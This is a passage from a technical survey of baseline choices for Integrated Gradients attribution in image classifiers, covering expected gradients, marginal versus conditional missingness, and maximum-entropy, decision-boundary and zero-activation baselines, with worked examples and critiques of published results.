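Kim and colleagues compared the methods on three image datasets and three networks. They scored them by adding and removing pixels in order of attribution, with higher scores being better. Spectral IG beat Blur IG with all three networks on ImageNet, but Blur IG did better than Spectral IG with ResNet-18 on photographs of pets and flowers. They also observe that edges dominate Blur IG's maps.

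Adding detail from coarse to fine does not by itself produce a good score. Kim and colleagues replaced the singular value decomposition with three other ways of ordering detail, and the average score fell from 0.40 to 0.35 with a Laplacian pyramid, 0.33 with wavelets and 0.27 with a cosine transform. Ordinary IG, which follows a straight line, averages 0.29 over the same nine combinations of dataset and network, so the cosine path did worse.

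In their figures for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, ordinary IG scored 0.16 from black and 0.30 from a blurred copy, while Blur IG scored 0.31. Most of Blur IG's advantage over black-baseline IG on this network may therefore come from its starting image. Spectral IG scored 0.34 from black, so changing only the path can also produce a large gain.

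## Baselines drawn from training images

Baselines can also be real photographs, rather than blurred copies of the input or random noise, and anyone who trains an image classifier has plenty of photographs. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) proposed expected gradients, a version of IG that uses training images as baselines.

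A single training photograph would make a bad baseline because its content would appear in the attribution map, as the outline of the microscope did in the earlier example. Expected gradients averages over many photographs, so no single one affects the map much.

### Averaging over a baseline distribution

Let $D$ be a probability distribution over images, with density $p_D$. Averaging IG over it gives pixel $i$ the attribution

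$$\phi_i(x) = \int \mathrm{IG}_i(x;\, x')\; p_D(x')\, dx',$$

where $\mathrm{IG}_i(x;\, x')$ is the IG attribution with baseline $x'$. Uniform noise is one choice of $D$. XRAI's pair of black and white images is another, with probability 1/2 each. Completeness holds for every baseline, so it also holds on average:

$$\sum_i \phi_i(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x')\big].$$

The attributions now add up to the difference between the input's score and the average score of the baselines.

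*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) applies the same average to other methods that use a baseline, including DeepLIFT and the Shapley value. It argues that constant baselines bias the attribution map, and that averaging makes any one baseline less likely to dominate. But averaging cannot remove a bias that all the baselines share. For example, if every image in $D$ has a black border, a black border in the input will still get zero attribution.

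In expected gradients, $D$ is the distribution that the training images came from. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* defends this choice by pointing out that supervised learning already assumes that training and test images share a distribution. $D$ has no known formula, but each training image is a sample from it, so we can sample from $D$ by picking training images at random.

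### One gradient per draw

The averaged formula contains two averages, one over baselines and one over the points on each path. The obvious way to compute it is to pick some baselines, run IG in full from each, and average the maps. Erion and colleagues instead treat the two as a single average:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

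To estimate this, pick a training image at random, pick $\alpha$ at random between 0 and 1, and blend the training image with the input in that proportion. Then compute one gradient at the blend and multiply it by the difference between the input and the training image. After $k$ repetitions, the average is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EG}}_i(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} (x_i - x'^{\,j}_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x'^{\,j} + \alpha^j (x - x'^{\,j})\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

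The blends look like double exposures, such as a goldfinch with a faint bus across it. Sarpong and Commey give the same formula under the name GradientSHAP.

### Three training images on four pixels

Suppose the four-pixel model was trained on three images. The input $(0,\ 0.2,\ 0.9,\ 1)$ has a score of 1.7, and each row shows its attributions with one training image as the baseline.

| Baseline | Its score | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sum |
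|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9) | 1.6 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2) | −1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| (0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

All four pixels get positive attributions, which add up to 1.4, the input's score minus the average score of 0.3. As with uniform noise, averaging over baselines in a linear model gives the same map as using the average image as the baseline, here $(0.4,\ 0.4,\ 0.6,\ 0.5)$. Pixels that match the average at their position still get zero attribution in such a model. In a large and varied set of photographs, that average is probably close to the brownish grey of the average-colour baseline.

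Expected gradients treats a missing pixel as if it could have held any value found at that position in the training images. The map therefore explains why this image scores higher or lower than training images do on average, rather than why it scores higher than an empty image.

The share of the score that the map accounts for depends on the number of classes. If an accurate classifier has $C$ equally common classes, its average probability for any one of them is about $1/C$. For ImageNet this is 0.001, so the attributions add up to nearly the whole probability, and the near-zero condition of 2017 holds automatically on average. For a medical network with two equally common classes, the average is 0.5, so if the network gives a scan a probability of 0.95, the map accounts for only 0.45. Average logits have no fixed value, so a user who explains a logit should report the average alongside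 the map.

### Convergence and cost

Expected gradients converges more slowly than IG. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* finds that expected gradients comes less close to completeness than IG with the same number of samples, and says that whether avoiding colour blindness justifies this drawback seems subjective.

Part of the error comes from picking $\alpha$ at random. For the saturated function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, with the baseline fixed at 0 so that only $\alpha$ varies, a draw gives 2 if $\alpha$ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The average is the correct value of 1, but after 500 draws the estimate still has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.045$. IG with 500 evenly spaced steps is within 0.004 of the correct value. Random draws would need 62,500 samples to bring the standard deviation down to 0.004. Spacing the values of $\alpha$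 evenly and pairing each with a random training image would remove much of this error without extra gradient evaluations.

The rest of the error comes from the choice of training images, and using one gradient per image is the best way to reduce it. In the four-pixel example, pixel 1's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.37 across the three baselines. If 500 gradients are divided into 50 steps from each of 10 random baselines, the average attribution has a standard deviation of 0.12. With one gradient from each of 500 baselines, the standard deviation falls to 0.017.

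In photographs, these errors look different from the speckle that noise baselines leave. Neighbouring pixels in a training image tend to be darker or lighter than average together, so a map that averages too few images contains faint traces of them. Pixel values in ImageNet have a standard deviation of about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a linear model with weights of 1, the traces have a standard deviation of about 0.05 after 20 draws and 0.01 after 500.

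The completeness check can pass on an unrepresentative draw if the user compares the sum of the attributions with $f(x)$ minus the average score of the images drawn. In the four-pixel model, drawing the first training image twice and the second once gives a sum of 0.97, which matches exactly, although the correct sum is 1.4. It is better to use the average score over the whole training set, computed once.

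Erion and colleagues designed the expected gradients estimator for training networks rather than for explaining single predictions. They penalise a network during training if its attributions have an undesirable pattern, such as large differences between neighbouring pixels. IG would need many gradients per image at every training step. With expected gradients, they found that one draw per image was enough, because the errors average out over the many images and steps, and because every training image serves as a baseline over one pass through the data.

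One draw may still not be enough to explain a photograph. Their own figures use 100 draws per image. With more draws, training also becomes slower and uses more memory. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports that training a ResNet-50 with 32 references took 1.12 seconds per step, compared with 0.0086 seconds for X-Gradient, a method that needs only one gradient. Memory use was 3.5 times as high.

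Some of the smoothest maps in the work of Erion and colleagues come from networks trained with the penalty. These maps are weak evidence about the baseline because the penalty changes the network itself. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, accuracy fell from 93% to 85% with the penalty, although the network performed better on noisy images.

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with IG on fixed models, using 18 benchmarks that keep or remove the features a method ranks highest. The data were synthetic, with correlated features, and included no images. Expected gradients did better on 17 of the benchmarks, though most of the gaps were small, such as 3.73 against 3.67. All 18 benchmarks used the same kind of data, so the reported p-value of 0.00007, which treats them as separate trials, overstates the evidence. Many of the benchmarks also replace removed features with averages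 or samples from the data, which may favour a method whose baselines also come from the data.

### When the baseline pixels are correlated

Drawing whole photographs keeps the relations between pixels, which independent noise destroys. The average image alone cannot reveal this difference, but a model with an interaction can. Let $f(x) = x_1 x_2$, with the input $(1, 1)$. For a baseline $(a, b)$, the first pixel's IG attribution is

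$$(1 - a)\int_0^1 \big(b + \alpha(1 - b)\big)\, d\alpha = \frac{(1 - a)(1 + b)}{2}.$$

Let $a$ and $b$ each be uniform between 0 and 1. If they are independent, the first pixel's average attribution is $0.5 \times 1.5 / 2 = 0.375$. If they are always equal, it is the average of $(1 - a^2)/2$, which is about 0.333. In each case, the second pixel has the same average attribution as the first, by symmetry.

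Each pixel taken alone has the same distribution in both cases, and the average image is the same, but the average score of the baselines differs. Two pixels that are always equal are bright at the same time, so their product averages 1/3 instead of 1/4. This leaves less of the input's score of 1 to attribute. A network that responds to fur or eyes depends everywhere on such combinations of pixels, which are rare in independent noise but about as common in training images as in photographs generally.

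Sundararajan and Najmi use the same product with black-or-white pixels to show that sampling each pixel separately from the training data can change the attributions. If half the training images are $(0, 0)$ and half are $(1, 1)$, the attributions add up to 0.5 when whole images are drawn as baselines, but to 0.75 when each pixel is drawn separately, because half of the baselines are then mixtures that never occur in the data.

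### Marginal and conditional missingness

Expected gradients draws its baselines independently of the input, so a photograph of a killer whale gets the same baselines as one of a fireboat. This is the marginal approach to missingness. In the conditional approach, the visible pixels limit what the missing ones could be. If the visible part shows a whale's tail in the sea, the covered part probably shows more whale.

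The difference is easiest to state with the coalitions of game theory. Let $S$ be the set of visible pixels and $N$ the set of all pixels. The two approaches define the score of a partly visible image as

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The marginal version pastes the visible pixels over a random training image. The conditional version averages the score over images that agree with the input on the visible pixels. The two versions give the same result if all pixels are independent, which is never true of photographs.

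Suppose two pixels are always equal in the data, each is uniform between 0 and 1, and the network uses only the first, so $f(x) = x_1$. For the input $(1, 1)$, marginal missingness and expected gradients both give the map $(0.5,\ 0)$. Under conditional missingness, seeing either pixel reveals the other, so either one alone raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the pixels can appear and gives $(0.25,\ 0.25)$, so half the credit goes to a pixel that the network ignores.

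The marginal version has the opposite weakness because it can create images that break the rule of the dataset. For example, it can paste a white first pixel next to a dark second one, and training did not determine how the network should respond to that image. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that marginal sampling often produces impossible combinations, and that drawing every feature separately makes this worse.

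Analysts in that study rated the variant that draws every feature separately as the clearest, but someone debugging a network also needs the map to be correct.

IG suffers less from this than masking does. If the same two pixels are equal in both the training image and the input, they are equal in every blend of the two, because IG's straight-line path preserves any linear relation that holds at both ends. The path does not preserve the relations that make a picture look like one scene, so the blends look like double exposures.

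IG also has no direct conditional version. Every pixel moves from baseline to input at the same rate, so there is never a set of fully visible pixels to condition on. Conditional missingness fits masking methods and the Shapley value, but it is hard to compute. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that it requires the conditional distribution for arbitrary sets of features. A 224 by 224 image has $2^{50176}$ sets of pixels.

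Looking up matching training images does not solve the problem, because a few pixels are usually enough to identify a photograph. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if each of an input's values occurs nowhere else in the data, any one feature identifies the input. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. They also tried accepting near matches, but the attributions then depended on how close a match had to be. For images, the practical substitute is a generative model that fills in the missing part.

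### The link to the Shapley value

The Shapley value of $v_{\text{marg}}$ is the average of single-baseline Shapley values over random baselines, just as expected gradients is an average of IG maps. The two methods therefore differ only in whether they use the Shapley value or IG for each baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi explain this difference by splitting each feature's change into $m$ small steps and treating each step as a separate player. As $m$ grows, the paths produced by adding the players in random order approach IG's straight line, along which all features advance evenly together.

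For the product $x_1 x_2$, IG and the Shapley value agree for every baseline. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, IG gives 180 and 36, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. Sarpong and Commey describe GradientSHAP as an estimator of the expected Shapley value, but the second example shows that this is not always exact for non-linear models. More samples bring the estimate closer to the average of IG over the baselines, which may differ from the expected Shapley value.

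### True to the model or true to the data

Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional missingness because it credits features that the model does not use. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression, and it used only three of its ten features. The conditional Shapley value gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. Such a result could mislead an auditor who wanted to confirm that a model ignores a patient's sex.

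Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that marginal and conditional attributions are both legitimate and that the choice depends on the purpose. Marginal attributions describe the model, while conditional attributions also reflect correlations in the data and split credit between related features. For the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, with normally distributed features of mean 0 and variance 1, the marginal attributions are $(1,\ 2,\ 3)$. If the last two features have correlation $\rho$, the conditional attributions are $(1,\ 2 + \rho/2,\ 3 - \rho/2)$, and the last two both approach 2.5 as $\rho$ approaches 1.

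Chen and colleagues support each side with an experiment. In the first, a model predicts whether applicants will default on a loan. For each applicant, they set the highest-ranked features to their averages, one after another, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster when the features were ranked by marginal attributions. This result was inevitable because the model's log odds are linear, and a marginal attribution in a linear model equals the change from setting that feature to its average. The experiment illustrates what "true to the model" means but is not independent evidence for it.

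The other experiment is more informative. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal attributions did, because they gave credit to relevant genes that the model had not used. Chen and colleagues also tried a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, and found that this helped marginal attributions reflect the correlations too. Some of the advantage of conditional attributions therefore came from compensating for the first model's tendency to use one gene per group.

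Marginal missingness suits image classifiers better when the question is what the network uses, as it usually is. A conditional map could highlight a whale's whole back because the pixels predict one another, even if the network uses only the white patch behind the eye. Chen and colleagues also think it is best to be true to the model for most uses of explanation methods. A researcher who wants to know which regions of an X-ray carry information about a disease has a better reason to prefer the conditional version, because the network is then only a tool.

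### Which training images to draw

Expected gradients draws baselines independently of the input, but a user can restrict the draw to certain classes. In the four-pixel example, the first training image resembles the input, dark on the left and bright on the right, and the second shows the reverse. Suppose the first belongs to the same class as the input and the second to the opposite class. With only the first image as a baseline, the map is $(0,\ -0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.1)$, which adds up to 0.1. With only the second, it is $(0.9,\ 0.4,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$, which adds up to 2.7.

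An attribution map computed with baselines from the image's own class shows how the image differs from others in that class, while one computed with opposite-class baselines shows what separates it from the other class. Both maps are valid, but the same-class map shows little of the evidence for the class, because features that the whole class shares largely cancel.

The map for the whole training set is an average of the maps for the separate classes, weighted by how common each class is. In ImageNet, the input's own class makes up about 0.1% of the images, so leaving it out changes almost nothing. With two equally common classes, it makes up half the images, so leaving it out matters a great deal. This may be why arguments for opposite-class baselines come from fields with few classes. *FRInGe* cites work in particle physics where averaging over background events (collisions without the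 signal being sought) gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zeros.

In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) choose baselines for explaining networks that classify scans of whole tissue slides. A scan is too large to process at once, so a first network turns each small patch into a list of numbers, and a second network classifies the slide from these lists. The baselines are also lists of numbers, not images. Vu and colleagues argue that a list of zeros may have an unintended meaning for the second network, that the dataset average leans towards the most common class, and that random patches may come from the same class as the input. For a slide with a tumour, they therefore draw the baseline patches from 30 slides without one.

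They also change what the method explains. Instead of the score for one class, their method, contrastive integrated gradients, explains the squared distance between all the logits at a point on the path and those at the baseline. Their test starts with patches from the opposite class, swaps in the slide's own patches in order of attribution, and records how soon the classification becomes correct. The results for one of their two classifiers include these, where higher is better:

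| Method | Breast cancer in lymph nodes | Squamous cell lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.356 | 0.200 |
| Plain gradient | 0.893 | 0.396 |
| IG | 0.891 | 0.396 |
| Expected gradients | 0.891 | 0.395 |
| Contrastive integrated gradients | 0.950 | 0.603 |

Every method in the table that needs a baseline uses the opposite-class one, so these numbers cannot be used to compare it with other baselines. The improvement comes from explaining a different quantity. IG and expected gradients do no better than the plain gradient, which has no baseline, so this test gives no evidence that the baseline helped them. With the other classifier, the gain on lymph nodes almost disappears (0.965 against 0.962). The new quantity is a squared distance, which grows whether the tumour score rises or falls, so a positive attribution no longer means that a patch supports the diagnosis.

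Opposite-class baselines can attribute a prediction to differences between the classes other than the tumour, a risk that Vu and colleagues do not measure. If the slides with tumours came from a different hospital and had a different stain, the stain would differ between input and baselines everywhere, and it would receive attribution if the network had learned to use it. This attribution would help a user find the shortcut. A user who wants to exclude the stain from the attribution could draw baselines with the same stain as the input, much as Sundararajan and Najmi suggest matching a loan applicant's baseline on features that the applicant cannot change.

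### The charge of overrating the background

In *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), Yang, Akhtar and colleagues accept that expected gradients eases colour blindness but claim that it often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. Their evidence is a handful of example maps, which they judge by how well the highlighted area matches the object. They do not measure how much attribution falls on the background across a dataset, or test whether the network ignores the background.

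A network may well use the background. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the digit. A network trained on it classifies more than 99% of images correctly, and removing the corner confirms that the network relies on it. Expected gradients highlights the corner, while a simple edge detector highlights the digit and looks more convincing. The edge detector would score better by the standard of Yang and colleagues. The corner is black in images of a zero, so integrated gradients with a black baseline would give it no attribution.

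Sampling error could also put attribution on a background that contains no evidence for the class. Yang and colleagues ran expected gradients with only 20 training images and one gradient for each, to match the 20 steps they used for IG. That is few enough to leave traces of the training images in the map, and they found that expected gradients improved with more samples. Their explanation is that a larger sample is more likely to include images similar to the input, but smaller sampling error would also explain the improvement.

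The other mechanism would remain even with unlimited samples. Let $x_1$ measure how much the centre of a picture looks like a goldfinch and $x_2$ how much the surroundings look like some rival object, with the score $f = x_1 - x_2$. A goldfinch in front of a plain sky is $(1, 0)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, the attribution map is $(1,\ 0)$. If half the training images have the rival object in the surroundings and none shows a goldfinch, expected gradients gives $(1,\ 0.5)$, so the sky gets credit for the rival object's absence. This is correct relative to the average training image, because that absence does raise the score, but a user who reads the map as showing what looks like a goldfinch will think the sky gets too much credit. The criticism therefore has some merit as a warning about interpretation, but the examples do not show that the attributions are wrong.

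Yang and colleagues propose drawing baselines only from images near the input. They start with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of zero, IG gives $(2.5,\ 3.5)$ at the input $(1.5,\ 1.5)$ and $(10,\ 6)$ at $(4,\ 4)$. They call this misleading because the formula that applies at both inputs weights $x_1$ three times as heavily as $x_2$. They say that a baseline in the same linear piece restores the ratio of 3 to 1.

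It does so only if both features differ from the baseline by the same amount. At $(4,\ 4)$ with the baseline $(3.8,\ 2)$, which lies in the same piece, the attributions are $(0.6,\ 2)$. A baseline in the same piece also brings back the saturation problem, because every attribution is zero if the score is flat there.

In practice, the method computes the logits of all the training images, groups them into nine clusters for one network and seven for another, and draws baselines from the input's cluster. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, a cluster holds more than 100 classes on average, far too many to share one linear piece, so the method is closer to drawing baselines from broadly similar classes. Photographs of birds often share skies and branches, so part of the background would cancel, just as shared features cancel in a same-class map. Cleaner backgrounds could therefore come from comparing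 the input with a narrower range of classes.

Yang and colleagues tested how fast the classifier's score rises as the highest-ranked pixels are restored, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Their method scored 0.487 on VGG-16 and 0.547 on ResNet-34, compared with 0.443 and 0.526 for expected gradients. When they deleted pixels instead, where lower is better, the two methods scored almost the same, with 0.175 against 0.180 on VGG-16 and 0.257 against 0.259 on ResNet-34. The plain gradient did much better than both in the deletion test on ResNet-34, scoring 0.175, although Yang and colleagues say that their method outperforms all the others throughout. Neither test separates the object from the background. Settling the charge would require measuring the share of attribution outside the object with 20, 500 and 5,000 training images, then replacing the backgrounds and measuring how much the scores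 change.

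## Baselines computed from the model or the image

Black, noise, blur and training-data baselines are made without using the network, so a user has to check afterwards whether they work as empty inputs for it. Several newer methods instead search for a baseline with a chosen property. Some look for an image for which the network scores all classes equally. Others look for an image that a person would accept as the same scene without the evidence for the class.

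### The image with maximum entropy

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argues that black and noise are uninformative to people and the average training image is uninformative about the dataset, but a baseline should be uninformative to the model. Tan measures this by the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c ,$$

which is 0 when the network is certain and reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when all $C$ classes are equally probable. The baseline is the image with the highest entropy:

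$$x' = \arg\max_x\; H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(F(x))\big),$$

where $F(x)$ is the list of all the logits. Gradient ascent finds it by repeatedly adjusting the pixels in the direction that raises the entropy. The result doesn't depend on the photograph being explained, so one run per network is enough. With 1,000 classes, each has a probability of 0.001 at the maximum, which meets the near-zero condition of 2017.

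The method assumes that a network would assign equal probability to every class if its input contained no information. But an image with plenty of information can produce the same output. A photograph that shows a cat and a dog equally clearly can lead a cat-or-dog classifier to assign 50% to each, which is the maximum entropy for two classes.

Many images can therefore maximize the entropy. Suppose the four-pixel score $f$ is the log-odds between two classes, so that the probability of the first class is $1/(1 + e^{-f})$. The entropy is then highest at every image that scores 0, and the one gradient ascent reaches depends on where it starts.

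The objective also doesn't require the image to look empty. Ascent from a photograph could end at a barely altered copy of it, and the second condition from 2017 was meant to exclude such adversarial cases.

Tan also tests a simpler version that uses only single-colour baselines. On small artificial datasets, where the relevant features are known, the colour that gave the most accurate IG attributions was close to the one with the highest entropy. MNIST has no such ground truth, so Tan uses a weighted vote of 17 attribution methods, which is not an independent standard because IG is one of them. The best colour was again close to the maximum-entropy colour for two networks. For two others, it moved in the same direction as the maximum-entropy colour but matched it less closely.

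The main comparison is an ablation test that replaces positively attributed pixels with the maximum-entropy image and measures how uncertain the network becomes. Higher average scores are better:

| Baseline for IG | Fully connected network, MNIST | Convolutional network, MNIST | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| Blur | 0.274 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
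| Maximum entropy, one colour | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Maximum entropy, any image | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |
| Random map, without IG | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |

The unrestricted maximum-entropy image is clearly best only on the first network. Even that result is hard to interpret, because the test also uses this image as its fill. Baseline and fill are equivalent in a linear model, so the test favours the baseline that matches its fill. On ResNet-18, the test barely separates most of the IG maps from a random map, which scores 0.322, not far below them.

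A more secure advantage of the maximum-entropy image is that its map stays the same when preprocessing adds a constant to every pixel value. If 0.5 is added and the network's first layer is adjusted to keep all the scores the same, the maximum-entropy image also shifts by 0.5. A baseline of numerical zeros does not shift, so it now represents a different colour and gives a different map. The same algebra applies to a shift that varies across the image, as long as the adjusted network returns the same scores, although Tan reports that no baseline gives the same map after such a shift. A convolutional layer usually cannot adjust for a varying shift, because it uses the same bias at every position.

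### The closest point on the decision boundary

With two classes, the maximum-entropy images lie on the decision boundary, where each class has a probability of 0.5. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) also requires the baseline to lie within the data distribution and to be the boundary point closest to the input. A missing pixel then takes the value it would have after the smallest realistic change to the input that makes the network give both classes equal probability.

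They want the closest point because IG's straight-line path from it to the image cannot cross the boundary again, since any such crossing would be closer to the image. The path from a more distant boundary point may cross again, and the average gradient then mixes parts of the boundary with different orientations. Completeness still holds in that case, so the map is not wrong, but it is harder to interpret.

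The closest point also affects the signs. The gradient at a boundary point is perpendicular to the boundary, and so is the line from the closest point to the input. The difference $x_i - x'_i$ is therefore a positive multiple of the gradient there, and their product is never negative. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, the attribution works out as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x)\, \frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

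All the baselines in this table are on the boundary of the four-pixel model, and the image is the usual $(0,\ 0.2,\ 0.9,\ 1)$. The baseline in the third row is the point where the line from this image to the opposite-class training image $(0.9,\ 0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.2)$ crosses the boundary.

| Choice of boundary point | Baseline | Attribution map |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-grey | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5) |
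| Arbitrary | (0.7, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.7, −0.1, 0.6, 0.5) |
| On the line to an opposite-class image | (0.57, 0.45, 0.52, 0.50) | (0.57, 0.25, 0.38, 0.50) |
| Closest | (0.425, 0.625, 0.475, 0.575) | (0.425, 0.425, 0.425, 0.425) |

The last map is uniform because all four weights have the same size, so it would be uniform for other images too. For example, if pixel 2 had a brightness of 0.7, the score would be 1.2 and the closest baseline would give each pixel 0.3. A mid-grey baseline would give pixel 2 an attribution of −0.2, because the pixel is lighter than the class favours. In a linear model, the closest baseline removes colour blindness, but the map then depends on the image only through its total score, and no pixel can count against the class.

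Morasso and colleagues find boundary points with Informed Baseline Search. The search starts at an image and picks a random training image from the class with the lower predicted probability. It moves a fraction of the way towards that image, equal to the difference between the predicted probability and 0.5, then runs the network again. If the other class now has the higher probability, the next target comes from the first class. The search stops when the probability is close enough to 0.5, and the user chooses the closest of the points found. Morasso and colleagues prove that the steps shrink to zero only at the boundary, but this does not guarantee that the search reaches it. They also shrink the steps over time to prevent looping, which can happen when there are few target images.

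The search offers some protection against adversarial baselines because it produces only mixtures of the input and training images, so it cannot add an arbitrary pattern. Without this restriction, the closest boundary point to a photograph is usually the photograph plus a faint pattern, which is what an adversarial attack looks for, and IG would attribute the score to that pattern. But mixtures of photographs look like double exposures, so they lie "within the data distribution" only in a loose sense. The closest mixture is also generally farther from the input than the true closest boundary point, so the guarantee about signs no longer applies.

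Morasso and colleagues test only on synthetic data with two classes. Their most image-like dataset has 2,500 simulated brain views in which 53 of 5,290 features are informative. On two-feature data, the search finds the same boundary as an exact method. The attributions from the closest baseline are all positive, while those from other baselines have mixed signs. These results confirm the geometry, but they do not show that the all-positive maps describe the network better. With 1,000 classes there is also more than one boundary, so the attribution for a goldfinch image would depend on whether the baseline was on the boundary with sparrows or with lemons.

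### The image with no activations

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, look for emptiness one step before the prediction. The last layer of a typical classifier calculates each logit as a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it, the penultimate layer, plus a constant called the bias:

$$f(x) = \sum_k v_k\, a_k(x) + b .$$

One method searches for a baseline image in which every activation $a_k$ is zero. The last layer then receives nothing from the image, so only the biases determine the prediction. This requirement rules out a photograph of a cat and a dog, which can give the two classes equal probabilities but would produce strong activations for both.

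Their method borrows from feature visualisation, which optimises images to show what parts of a network respond to. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a strength $r$ and a phase $\varphi$, which sets its position. Picard and colleagues fix the strengths at their averages over the dataset and adjust only the phases:

$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\min_{\varphi}\; \big\lVert a\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\rVert^2, \qquad x' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi^{*}}),$$

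where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. Fixing the strengths stops the optimiser from adding more fine detail than an average photograph contains, which makes adversarial speckle less likely. It does not make the image look empty to a person, and Picard and colleagues do not want it to. They argue that people see a grey patch as hiding something, whereas a network trained on photographs may read content into it. For nine ImageNet models, the search produced very different images, depending on the architecture and how the model had been trained.

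They also argue that such an image should not be far out-of-distribution for the model. If all its activations are zero, its distance from the closest training image in activation space is the length of that image's activation vector. This distance is small only if some training image produces weak activations. As they acknowledge, the optimisation has many local minima, so it may stop before the activations reach zero.

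Picard and colleagues built the image as a fill for ablation tests, and report that it balances removing information and staying in distribution better than standard fills do. They did not use it as a baseline for IG. If it were used as one and the activations really were zero, the attributions would add up to $f(x) - b$, the part of the logit that comes from the network's features, which would be easy to interpret. But the image still has a definite colour at every pixel, so IG would assign zero attribution wherever the photograph matched it, and the differences $x_i - x'_i$ would carry the baseline's texture into the map. Averaging over several optimised images from different random starts might reduce both effects.

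### A reference that is not an image

*FRInGe* adopts Tan's idea of maximum entropy but applies it to the prediction. Its reference is the uniform distribution, which gives every class a probability of $1/C$, and it does not specify which image should produce that prediction. The method starts at the photograph and changes it in small steps until the prediction is approximately uniform.

FRInGe guides its steps with a sequence of target predictions that runs from the current prediction to the uniform one. The square roots of a prediction's probabilities form a point on a sphere of radius 1, since the probabilities add up to 1. FRInGe places the targets at equal intervals along the shortest arc between the points for the current and uniform predictions. If an ImageNet classifier is almost certain of "goldfinch", the halfway target gives that class a probability of 52%, and the other 999 classes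 share the rest.

At each step, the method computes a change to the image that moves the prediction towards the next target. It limits how much the prediction and the pixels can change per step, and it penalises changes that vary sharply between neighbouring pixels. To calculate each pixel's attribution, the method multiplies the gradient of the class's logit by the pixel's change at each step, adds up the results along the path, and reverses the sign because the path leads away from the photograph.

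The image where the path ends, $x_T$, is in effect still a baseline, and the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x_T)$. Because $x_T$ differs from one photograph to the next, maps of two photographs do not share a baseline, even for the same class. The prediction at $x_T$ may also not be fully uniform. Limiting the change in pixels more tightly made the numerical sum more accurate but left the final prediction farther from its target.

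For the four-pixel model with two classes, FRInGe without its smoothness terms moves along the weight vector to the closest point on the decision boundary. It attributes 0.425 to every pixel, which is the same map that the baseline proposed by Morasso and colleagues gives. Differences between the two methods come from non-linearity, having more than two classes, and FRInGe's smoothness terms.

*FRInGe* notes that invisible perturbations can change a network's prediction and that convolutional networks can use fine detail that people ignore. In experiments without the smoothing, the image changed in speckles and the maps scored worse. This is direct evidence that a search for a neutral prediction tends to find adversarial changes unless something prevents it. The smoothing reduces the problem but also reduces detail at object boundaries, as can be seen in one of the published maps.

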